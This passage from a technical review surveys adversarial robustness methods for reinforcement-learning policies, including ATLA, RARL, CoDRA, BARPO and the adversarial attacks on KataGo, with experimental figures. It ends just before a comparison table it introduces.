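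Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA converged reliably on all four robots, but their checkpoints' scores under the robust Sarsa attack did not rise steadily. The Walker2d policy with memory and penalty scored 882, 1,744, 739, 2,550 and 3,239 at successive fifths of its training. Hopper scored 3,181 after four fifths and 2,244 at the end. Ordinary variation between checkpoints could also produce such swings, but a developer would be wise to test several checkpoints under attack before choosing one.

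One way to avoid the problem is to do without a second learner. According to *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), Zongo and colleagues did this for aircraft separation by calculating the disturbance directly from the gradient of the value function. Another way is to freeze the adversary. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) does this, altering only a share of the observations in each training batch and adding a penalty like SA-PPO's. Freezing the adversary prevents it and the policy from adapting to each other in a cycle, but the policy may learn to withstand only that adversary.

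### Overfitting to one adversary

ATLA runs the same risk, since the policy learns only from the adversaries that arise during its own training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, retrained six hardening methods and attacked each policy with 2,328 newly trained attackers. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's return fell from 5,401 without an attack to 343 under the most damaging one, and on Walker2d it fell from 6,132 to 222. A version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD instead of SA-RL did better on those two robots, with lowest returns of 1,934 and 1,624, but worse on Hopper, where its lowest return was 615 compared with 869 for ordinary ATLA.

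Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps and left out memory and the extra penalty to compare the methods on their own, so these figures don't show ATLA at its best. But the tests do show how easily a developer can overestimate robustness. An attacker's strength depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate. When Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of PA-AD on each method, the strongest 5% against one method had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. A developer who reuses the settings that broke an older policy may therefore wrongly conclude that a new one is safe. Averages can also mislead, because the policy with the best average return over all attackers was not the one that avoided catastrophic failures. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation, about 8,300 processor-hours per robot for the six methods.

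Andam and colleagues also found a bug in the original SA-PPO code. The search for the worst observation starts at a flat point, and random noise should move it off that point. The bug shrinks this noise, so the search hardly moves early in training. Later code built on the original has the same bug, so some published results for the penalty come from a weaker search than the papers describe.

### Acting cautiously but learning from true states

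Two methods from 2026 try to gain robustness without a learned adversary in training. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, started from a 2024 method by Sun and Zheng that keeps track of a *belief*, the set of true states consistent with everything the policy has observed and done. The calculation is the one in the car example. At each step the method discards the states that the new observation rules out, then works out where the remaining ones could lead after the chosen action. The policy takes the action with the best worst case over the belief M:

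$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M \cap B(\hat s)} Q(m, a)$$

Suppose the belief contains two positions. Going forward is worth 7 in the first and −10 in the second, while turning left is worth 4 and 3. A policy that trusted an observation of the first position would go forward. The cautious rule turns left because its worst value is then 3 rather than −10.

The 2024 method applies this worst-case reasoning both to its actions and to its learning targets. The cautious targets have a theoretical drawback, in that repeated updates may never settle on a solution. The cautious actions cost time, because every decision requires a search over the belief. Pessimistic-behaviour/greedy-target Q-learning, or *PB-GT*, was a test of whether the developer could keep the benefit without either. During training, an attacker alters the observations and the policy acts on them cautiously. The learning target,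 however, is the ordinary one, computed from the true next state s′:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

In use, the policy drops the belief and simply takes the action with the highest Q-value for what it observes.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid. The reward is −1 for each move, 10 for reaching the gold and −10 for hitting the bomb, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The adversary can shift the observed position by one cell. The researchers trained 500 copies of each method and combined each set of learned Q-values with both ways of acting. In the table, "own attackers" are adversaries trained against the same rule for acting. The last column shows each copy's worst result across 21 attackers and no attack, averaged over the copies.

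| Learned Q-values | Action in use | Clean return | Own attackers | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Highest Q-value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Highest Q-value | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Cautious targets | Highest Q-value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Cautious targets | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |

PB-GT performed barely better than standard Q-learning under attack. Most of the protection came from acting cautiously at deployment. Judged by the worst result, the cautious rule for choosing actions beat the simple one in 90% of copies with cautious targets and in 76% with PB-GT's Q-values. Cautious targets added a further gain, beating PB-GT's Q-values in 65% of copies when both policies acted cautiously. PB-GT gained so little because attacks during training change which states it visits but not the targets it learns from. With enough visits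 to every state, it learns the same values as standard Q-learning and is just as easy to mislead.

For the pole-balancing task CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues added only the cautious rule to standard networks that had never trained under attack. The pole stayed up for the full 500 steps under random noise and under a random search for harmful changes. Without the rule, the same networks averaged 291 and 300 steps, and PB-GT averaged 131 and 134. Both attacks are fairly weak, though. Stronger attacks on the pole's sensors, with twice the budget, brought the cautious policy down to about 140 steps.

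On the grid, the cautious rule often did worse with no attacker than standard Q-learning did against its own attackers. The belief rarely shrank to a single cell, and with three or four possible positions near a bomb, the policy wandered until time ran out in about 70% of clean episodes. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell error is too large for such a small map. On the other two tasks, the cautious rule lost little or no performance when there was no attacker. Decisions also took 2 to 34 times as long, although the slowest took only about a millisecond. The belief in the CartPole test relied on the exact equations of motion, which a developer would not have for a car in traffic.

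### Reweighting recorded episodes

Andam and colleagues propose adversarial importance sampling, or *Advis*, in the same paper as their tests. It estimates how a policy would perform under attack from episodes without an attack. Importance sampling is a standard statistical technique that uses data from one policy to estimate the return of another, by giving more weight to episodes that the second policy would have produced more often than the first.

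Suppose a driving policy brakes before a bend with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. Braking leads to a return of 10 and accelerating to 0, so ten typical episodes average 9. Bounds on the network show that an altered observation could change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can calculate the policy's average return under that disturbance by reweighting the original ten episodes, without running any attacked ones. Each of the nine braking episodes gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the accelerating episode gets 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the weighted average is 6.

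For longer episodes, the weights multiply:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\prod_t \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right] R_i$$

Here N is the number of episodes, R_i is the return of episode i, π is the policy that collected the data, and π^wc gives the same pessimistic action probabilities that RADIAL uses for PPO. Multiplying the weights lets the estimate account for disturbances that are harmful only in combination, which RADIAL's step-by-step loss misses. The training loss then rewards a high estimate or penalizes the gap between the estimate and the clean return. No version was best on every robot.

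Multiplying the ratios also makes the estimate unstable. If every ratio in a 1,000-step episode is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. A few episodes could then determine the result. Andam and colleagues therefore raise the attack budget gradually, divide the weights by their sum, and apply the method to short stretches of an episode, although shorter stretches capture less of an attack's later harm. The method also picks the pessimistic probabilities separately for each recorded action, and there may be no single altered observation that produces them all. The probabilities are therefore only approximate, and the estimate can guide training but can't serve as a certificate.

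Advis needs neither the extra simulator steps that ATLA uses to train an adversary nor the additional value network that WocaR requires. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as standard PPO. SA-PPO took 1.9 times as long, ATLA 2.1 times, and ATLA with PA-AD 3.9 times.

It also had the highest worst-case return on all three robots in the main comparison. On Hopper its lowest return was 1,569, compared with 1,129 for SA-PPO, the next best. On Walker2d its lowest was 2,155, compared with 1,624 for ATLA with PA-AD. On HalfCheetah it led RADIAL by only 4,111 to 4,028, a gap far smaller than the variation between episodes. But its clean return was lower on Hopper, at 2,600 compared with 3,555 for SA-PPO, and on Walker2d, at 4,627 compared with 6,129. SA-PPO also did better on Walker2d when Andam and colleagues averaged over the worst 5% of attackers instead of taking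 the single worst.

### True states and a known budget

All these methods require the developer to tell a true observation from an altered one during training. Fischer and colleagues need the unaltered frame to find the right action, ATLA's adversary takes the true state as input, and PB-GT computes its targets from the true state. A simulator supplies the true state, but a log from a real car contains only sensor readings, which may already be wrong. If a reading is wrong, a method that trains on the log would search for disturbances around that reading instead of the true observation.

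The developer must also choose the attack budget in advance. If the real error exceeds it, the cautious rule can fail badly, because the belief may no longer include the true state. Trained policies lose their protection more gradually. Andam and colleagues trained the Advis policy for Walker2d with a budget of 0.05 and then attacked it with robust Sarsa. It scored at least 3,190 at that budget, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1, so a sensor error twice as large as expected would remove most of the benefit.

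## Training against disturbed forces, actions and opponents

A policy that observes the true state perfectly can still fail if a gust hits the machine, a motor responds weakly or another driver cuts in. To prepare the policy for such events, the adversary has to disturb forces, actions or opponents during training rather than the policy's observations.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

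*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced *RARL*, the best-known method of this kind. It borrows from control engineering the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, for example, the robot moves as if something were pushing its feet backwards. A policy that copes with any force up to a certain size should therefore also cope with simulator errors equivalent to such forces.

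RARL treats training as a game between two players. At each step both observe the state s. The policy π chooses an action a, the adversary ν chooses a force w, and the next state depends on both. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. The aim is to find

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right]$$

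which is the highest return the policy can secure against the most harmful adversary. At this solution, called an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

One of the test tasks is an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart that slides along a rail. The policy pushes the cart to keep the pole upright, while the adversary pushes the middle of the pole. In Walker2d, the adversary pushes both feet. The developer decides where and how hard the adversary can push, and can also give it powers the policy lacks, such as changing the friction during an episode.

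Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in ATLA, except that each can get several updates per turn. With a force limit of zero, this is standard training. Raising the limit makes the policy practise on worse and worse outcomes, until the adversary is so strong that the policy always fails and learns nothing.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. On four tasks, including Walker2d and Hopper, the policies trained with the adversary had a higher average return even when nothing disturbed them. On the easier pendulum task, the two groups did about equally well. The gain on the other four may be partly because standard training was unreliable at the time. Pinto and colleagues say only a small fraction of runs on a task like Walker2d produced a stable walk.

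### Domain randomization

Domain randomization prepares a policy for the same kinds of change without an adversary. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws physical properties such as masses and friction at random from ranges the developer sets. Training optimizes the policy's average performance across these episodes.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested both methods on the inverted pendulum. Their domain randomization multiplied the pole's mass by a factor between 0.25 and 8 and the cart's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2, over about 1,000 training episodes. Suppose a policy fails only when the pole is very light (a factor below 0.3) and the cart very heavy (a factor above 1.8). Under their distribution, that combination would occur in about 0.4% of episodes, or roughly four times during training. An adversary that controlled the masses could choose it in every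 episode. However, random sampling needs no second learner, and the policy cannot overfit to one opponent's behaviour.

The table gives the average cost per episode, which rises as the pole tilts and the cart strays from the centre, so lower is better. The RARL adversary could apply a force of at most 2.5 in training. In the test, the force was constant and did not react to the policy.

| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
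|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

Domain randomization helped the policy handle changed masses, which it had seen in training, but the policy did much worse than a standard one under a steady push. RARL made almost no difference in either case, so these results show no sign that training against forces also helps with changed masses. The pendulum is an easy task, though, and a standard policy already recovers well on it.

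With either method, the developer has to choose in advance a range that matches the real world, as with an attack budget for observations. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier adversarial methods assumed the range was well chosen. It proposes a method meant to produce a policy suited to real conditions even when the range lets the adversary choose unrealistically hard ones.

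### Disturbed actions

An adversary can also alter the commands that the policy sends to the motors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that this requires no access to the simulator. This kind of training is therefore easy to set up.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) train a second agent to issue harmful commands. In one version, the adversary's command replaces the policy's with a small probability. In the other, the machine carries out a weighted average of the two commands, so if the adversary's weight is 10%, a command of 1.0 from the policy and −1.0 from the adversary produce 0.8.

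Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid training an adversary. They let the disturbance δ change each part of the action by at most ε, and train an extra value network, Q_adv, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} Q_{adv}(s', a' + \delta)$$

where a′ is the action the policy intends in the next state. WocaR uses a similar target, but it first has to work out which actions an altered observation could cause. Here the possible actions are simply those within ε of the intended one.

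The worst-case value favours actions with safe neighbours. Suppose pushing a cart with a force of 0.8 is worth 10, but a force of 0.9 is worth only 2 because the cart hits the end of the rail. A force of 0.3 is worth 8, and every force between 0.2 and 0.4 is worth at least 7. A standard policy picks 0.8. If the motor can be off by 0.1, the worst-case value of 0.8 is at most 2, so 0.3 is better.

Nie and colleagues train the policy to raise a weighted average of the ordinary value and the worst-case value. When an update that improves one would make the other worse, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining the two gradients.

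On the four-legged Ant, a policy trained with the standard algorithm TD3 earned a reward of 5,548 without disturbances and 719 under the strongest attack. The new method raised these figures to 6,228 and 2,853. A policy trained with the older approach, which uses a trained adversary, earned 705 and 56, so it had barely learned to walk. On Walker2d under the strongest attack, the new method earned 1,172 and the older one 1,070, a difference well within the statistical error.

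Adding random noise to the actions during training gave mixed results. Under the strongest attack tested, it raised the return of the TD3 Ant policy to 2,130 but lowered that of a PPO policy on Walker2d from 1,319 to 899. This attack chose each disturbance with a value network like Q_adv, trained afresh for each policy. A separately trained adversary might have done more damage.

### Objects in unexpected places

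Some disturbances are present when the episode begins. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied them in the video game Overcooked, where two characters put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. A single policy controlled both characters. Before play, the adversary could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or some onions in a pot. All of these arrangements can occur in ordinary play.

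The attack uses the policy's gradients to estimate how much each possible change would reduce the probability of the actions the policy normally takes. It discards arrangements that are common in normal games and combines the most harmful of the rest.

In one kitchen, a standard policy scored about 400 points in the usual arrangement, 36 after random changes and 5 after targeted ones. So a natural adversarial condition, such as an onion left on a counter, can disable the policy without an attacker. Training with RADIAL, which protects against tiny changes to every input number, helped little. The RADIAL policy scored 288 in the usual arrangement, 48 after random changes and 51 after targeted ones.

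Training directly in altered kitchens runs into a problem. A policy that never delivers any soup never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu's method, *Boosted Adversarial Training* (BAT), therefore has two stages:

1. Supervised learning trains a copy of the policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as the original acts in the normal one. The copy only has to match the original loosely, so that it doesn't learn to ignore the changes.
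2. Reinforcement learning then improves the copy in a mixture of normal, randomly altered and deliberately altered kitchens.

In the same kitchen, the resulting policy scored 460 in the usual arrangement, 279 after random changes and 196 after targeted ones. Reinforcement learning on the same mixture without the first stage gave 392, 173 and 91. In two of the six kitchens, however, skipping the first stage gave slightly better results under targeted changes. All of the kitchens are small two-dimensional grids, and Wang and Liu leave three-dimensional and real settings to future work.

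### Why the game is unstable

Alternating training can cycle without making progress, as it did with the swapped observations. An adversary that applies forces can also learn faster than the policy, because knocking a robot over is easier than making it walk. Once the robot is on the ground, almost every action earns the same low reward, so the policy learns little about which actions are better.

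The value estimates are affected too, because they describe the return against the current adversary and go out of date as soon as it changes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) also says the equilibrium may be prohibitively hard to find for deep networks, because the return does not have the simple shape that gradient methods need. Its method, *QARL*, starts with an adversary that acts partly at random and reduces the randomness as training goes on.

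### Several critics instead of one

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, tackle the unreliable value estimates. Their method, built on QARL, gives the policy and the adversary several value networks each, known as critics. Random differences in the starting weights and in the design of the critics make them disagree where they have little experience. UACER combines their estimates as

$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\, \sigma_Q$$

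where μ_Q is the average estimate, σ_Q is the standard deviation, and β(n) falls from about 1 towards 0 as the round number n increases.

Suppose three critics value one action at 4, 5 and 9, and all of them value another at 7. The first action has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.6. Early in training, the two are added to give 8.6, so the policy tries the first action instead of the second. Late in training, the first action counts as only 6, so the policy prefers the second. The early preference for actions the critics disagree on is the opposite of WocaR's caution, but it applies only while the policy still has time to learn from its mistakes.

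Wu and colleagues tested each policy against a new adversary trained to defeat it. On a hopping task, UACER achieved a return of 97, while none of the four older adversarial methods exceeded 15. On a pole swing-up task that gives a reward only for success, UACER achieved 335 and the next best method 111. UACER's return on that task also fell less between consecutive evaluations, by 17% on average compared with 36% for QARL.

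The UACER paper also offers a proof that the combined estimate approaches the true value. The proof assumes that each critic is right on average and treats the average of a few critics as if it had no error. These assumptions make it weaker than it looks, so the case for UACER depends on the experiments, each of which used five training runs.

### An adversary that holds back

A different remedy is to stop the adversary from wasting training time on hopeless situations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, do this in *RACER* by changing the adversary's reward to

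$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big)$$

where r_p is the policy's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing. R(s) is zero in safe states and grows as, for example, the torso drops below a set height.

Suppose the height limit is 1 metre and each metre below it adds 2 to R(s). A push lowers the robot's torso to 0.6 metres, so R(s) is 0.8, and cuts the robot's reward from 0.9 to 0.3. This raises an ordinary adversary's reward from −0.9 to −0.3, but lowers that of RACER's adversary from −0.9 to −1.1, because RACER also subtracts R(s). RACER's reward therefore favours disturbing a robot that is walking well and easing off when one is about to fall. In a test on a running robot, this gave higher returns than ignoring the risk or pushing harder in risky states.

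RACER also penalizes disagreement between critics. Its underlying algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating. If an adversary makes the estimates diverge, say to 4 and 10 when the true value is 7, the lower one is far too low. The penalty brings the estimates closer together without forcing them to be equal.

The table shows returns against newly trained adversaries on the two tasks common to both papers. The papers list identical figures for the older methods, which makes UACER and RACER easy to compare. The ± values give the spread over five training runs.

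| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |

UACER's lead on Walker-Run is the only clear difference. On a third task, Hopper-Stand, RACER averaged 190 and RARL 153, but RACER's spread was 191, so that lead means little. The effect of the critic penalty is also unclear. Of the four strengths tried, the strongest and the second weakest did better than using no penalty in all four tasks, but the second strongest did worse in all four. With only five runs per setting, much of this could be chance.

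RACER's adversary no longer searches for the worst case, so the policy gets less practice at recovering when the robot is close to falling. Real gusts can be just as strong when the robot is already off balance.

### Making the adversary pay for force

Lee and Lee keep the adversary from pushing too hard by changing what it tries to maximize. In their method, *CoDRA*, the adversary tries to raise the ratio

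$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\text{total cost to the policy}}{\text{total squared size of the disturbances}}$$

and the policy tries to lower it. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that limits how much a disturbance can be amplified by a system. The algorithm works with the logarithm of the ratio, so the adversary follows the gradient

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

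If the adversary pushes 10% harder, the squared size of its disturbance rises by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the policy's cost rises by more than 21%. The policy's updates have the same direction as they would in RARL and differ only in size.

In theory, the adversary could also raise the ratio by applying almost no disturbance, because the policy has some cost even when undisturbed, and dividing that cost by a tiny disturbance gives a huge ratio. The practical algorithm weakens this incentive by adding 1 to both denominators in the gradient.

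CoDRA did best on a double pendulum, where a second pole stands on the first and a fall ends the episode. Under a constant force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA's policies and in 54% to 100% with those of the five main competing methods. At a force of 6, just above the adversary's limit of 5, it fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA and 87% to 100% with the others. Training with random pushes instead of a learned adversary was the strongest alternative at small forces, but its cost at a force of 2 was four times CoDRA's.

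The benefit did not extend to every change in mass. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a policy whose actions were occasionally replaced during training. On the single pendulum, CoDRA had a higher cost than standard training, both without a disturbance and under a force of 6. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would be most destructive. Their test forces were constant, so the results do not show how CoDRA would perform against an adversary trained to defeat it.

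### Opponents that win by playing badly

Other agents can disturb a policy through their behavior alone. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes experiments with simulated humanoid robots that compete in simple sports. The policies under attack had learned by *self-play*, in which a policy trains against versions of itself. A new opponent then trained against a victim whose policy was frozen, for less than 3% as many steps as the victim had trained.

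In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground and flailed, never standing up or touching the runner, yet the runner usually lost. A runner that could not see the blocker's position did much better against this blocker and worse against normal ones. The adversarial blocker therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, even though the runner's observations of the other robot's body were accurate.

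Retraining the runner against the blocker made it robust to that blocker and only slightly worsened its performance against normal ones. Repeating the attack produced another blocker that tripped the retrained runner.

### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid policies were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have come from limited skill. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, is a much harder target. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. KataGo plays better when it takes more search steps per move.

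Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

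The first adversary exploited the rules by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack.

The second adversary exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo failed to respond to the danger. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

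Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it plays Go so badly that even amateurs can beat it. It needed only one kind of position that KataGo misjudged to win, and could play badly in all others. Self-play apparently did little to teach KataGo about these rings, because its only opponent had the same blind spot. Human experts later learned the trick and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

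### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-built positions containing the dangerous rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used, it won 92% of games. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, after which it could not legally recapture. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo took 512 search steps per move.

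In February 2024, the developer added positions from these newer attacks to KataGo's training. An adversary from another round of training formed a larger, more elongated ring and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games at 65,536 search steps.

The second defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, but the last adversary still beat the last KataGo 42% of the time at 65,536 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary outside the nine rounds, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

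The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board and might misjudge a ring that stretches across it. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top humans, but it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it, which also used a ring.

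| Go program | Win rate of the earlier adversary | Win rate of an adversary trained against this program |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | – | 97% (4,096 steps) |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 steps) |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536 steps) |
| Nine rounds of training | Under 5% (256 steps) | 42% (65,536 steps) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 steps) | 78% (65,536 steps) |

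The rows use different numbers of search steps, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The first two defences made attacks harder. The original KataGo lost 72% of games even with ten million steps, while the versions in the third and fourth rows lost about half or fewer with far less search.

### Why new attacks kept working

Almost all the successful attacks used a ring, but the ring's size and position varied, as did the shape of the stones inside it. A human player who has understood one ring can defend against the others. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular arrangements instead of the general danger, so each variation was partly new to it.

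The attacker also has the advantage of training after the defender has finished. Once a program is frozen, an adversary can train against that exact version indefinitely and needs to find only one mistake that the program repeats, while the defender has to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet. In the nine-round experiment, the defender's search for attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could be trained on.

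Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also propose letting the policy keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker would no longer have a fixed target. In a critical application, this would create a new difficulty, because the policy in use would no longer be the one its developers had tested.

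Go should be an easier case than most because the rules limit the possible moves, a simulator reproduces the game exactly, and the policy is trained to play well against a hostile opponent. A self-driving car in traffic has none of these advantages. The flailing blocker and the badly played Go games show that an opponent can make a policy fail without skill or physical contact, by behaving in a way the policy has never learned to handle. Other drivers could therefore cause a failure even though most are not trying to.

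## What robustness costs in normal conditions

All these methods aim to raise a policy's return under attack. But deployed policies usually operate without an adversary, and in those conditions a hardened policy often earns a lower return than a standard one.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. In the first two-state example, the adversary can swap the observations, so a policy can secure an average value of 5 under attack only by ignoring them. That policy then earns 5 instead of 10 when there is no attack.

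The ISA-MDP assumes that no allowed disturbance changes the right action. Under this assumption, the policy with the highest clean return also has the highest worst-case return, so any loss of clean return must come from the training.

### Standard and max-min training

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li and colleagues measured the loss of performance in normal conditions on four simulated robots. They compared standard PPO with *max-min training*, which maximizes the lowest return an adversary can force. The policy first runs undisturbed while its steps are recorded. For each step, a gradient search looks for an observation in B(s) that makes the policy less likely to take a good action or more likely to take a bad one. The policy then trains on its choices at those observations.

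Each cell shows the clean return followed by the lowest return under the six standard attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

On Ant, max-min training cut the clean return from 5,381 to 1,709 but raised the worst return from −3,107 to 1,648. The loss of clean return ranged from 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues also report the share of clean return each policy lost under attack. The max-min Ant policy lost less than 4%, but this measure overstates the robustness of weak policies, because a robot that barely moves has little return to lose.

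On the harder Humanoid task, max-min training had no benefit. The max-min policy scored 551 without an attack and 522 under the robust Sarsa attack, compared with 5,227 and 910 for the standard policy.

One result on Hopper suggests that robustness did not require such a large loss. The max-min policy averaged 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under the critic attack. Since small errors in its readings raised its score, training had apparently stopped well short of a good policy.

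### Why training stops at poor policies

Gradient training adjusts the network's weights to raise the objective and stops where no small change helps. The objective can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a policy and its height is the return. Max-min training lowers each point by the amount the strongest adversary can take away, which is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. According to Li and colleagues, this leaves many poor but robust policies on separate hills with deep valleys between them. Training that starts near one of these hills climbs it and stops at the top.

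They illustrate this with another two-state problem, in which the adversary can again show either observation in either state.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | −0.45 | 30% |
| 1 | b | −0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | a | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | b | 0.50 | 1% |

State 2 is the better state, and action a is how the agent reaches it and stays there. With γ = 0.9, always playing a is the best policy with or without an attack, and its value averaged over the two states is 1.03. The adversary can't harm this policy because it ignores the observation. Always playing b is equally immune but has a value of only −0.65.

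Standard training can get from the second policy to the first. Playing action a only in state 2 raises the value to 0.22, and playing it in both states raises it to 1.03. Max-min training can't take the first of these steps, because even a small move in that direction lowers the worst-case value. If the policy plays action a only when it observes state 2, the adversary swaps the observations. The policy then incurs the penalty for action a in state 1 and plays action b in state 2, which almost always sends it back to state 1, and the value is −2.09.

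Playing action a more often in both states doesn't help at first either. A policy that plays a 40% of the time, regardless of what it observes, is worth about −0.93. Every small change therefore makes the worst case worse, and training stays at −0.65, where about a third of the starting policies ended up.

The example proves that such traps can exist, but they may not have caused the losses on the robots. Li and colleagues also prove that max-min training approaches a stopping point of this general kind, which need not be the best policy. They acknowledge that the proof's smoothness assumptions may not hold for deep networks. Stronger support comes from their finding that a gentler adversary produced better policies, both with and without an attack.

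### BARPO

In max-min training the adversary and the policy have exactly opposite goals. Li and colleagues' remedy, *BARPO* (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization), gives the adversary a different goal. It picks the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, whether or not the change does harm:

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

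The policy then trains to maximize its reward under this adversary. Because this adversary does no more harm than the strongest one, the reward landscape is never lower than in max-min training, and some of its valleys should be shallower.

SA-PPO and BARPO search for the same altered observation. SA-PPO penalizes the change in action probabilities, while BARPO trains the policy to choose good actions at that observation. Suppose a driving policy brakes for an obstacle with probability 0.7, and an altered image raises this to 0.9. SA-PPO penalizes the increase even though braking is right, but BARPO does not train the policy to reverse it.

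The full method adds this adversarial loss, multiplied by a weight κ, to the ordinary PPO loss. The ordinary loss accounts for much of the recovered clean return. When Li and colleagues added it to max-min training, the clean return on Ant rose from 1,709 to about 5,390, but the worst return fell from 1,648 to 1,185. Using the gentler adversary as well gave a clean return of 5,024 and a worst return of 2,825. Even without the ordinary loss, BARPO had higher clean and worst returns than plain max-min training on all four robots.

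The next table compares BARPO with three earlier methods, again giving the clean return followed by the lowest return under attack.

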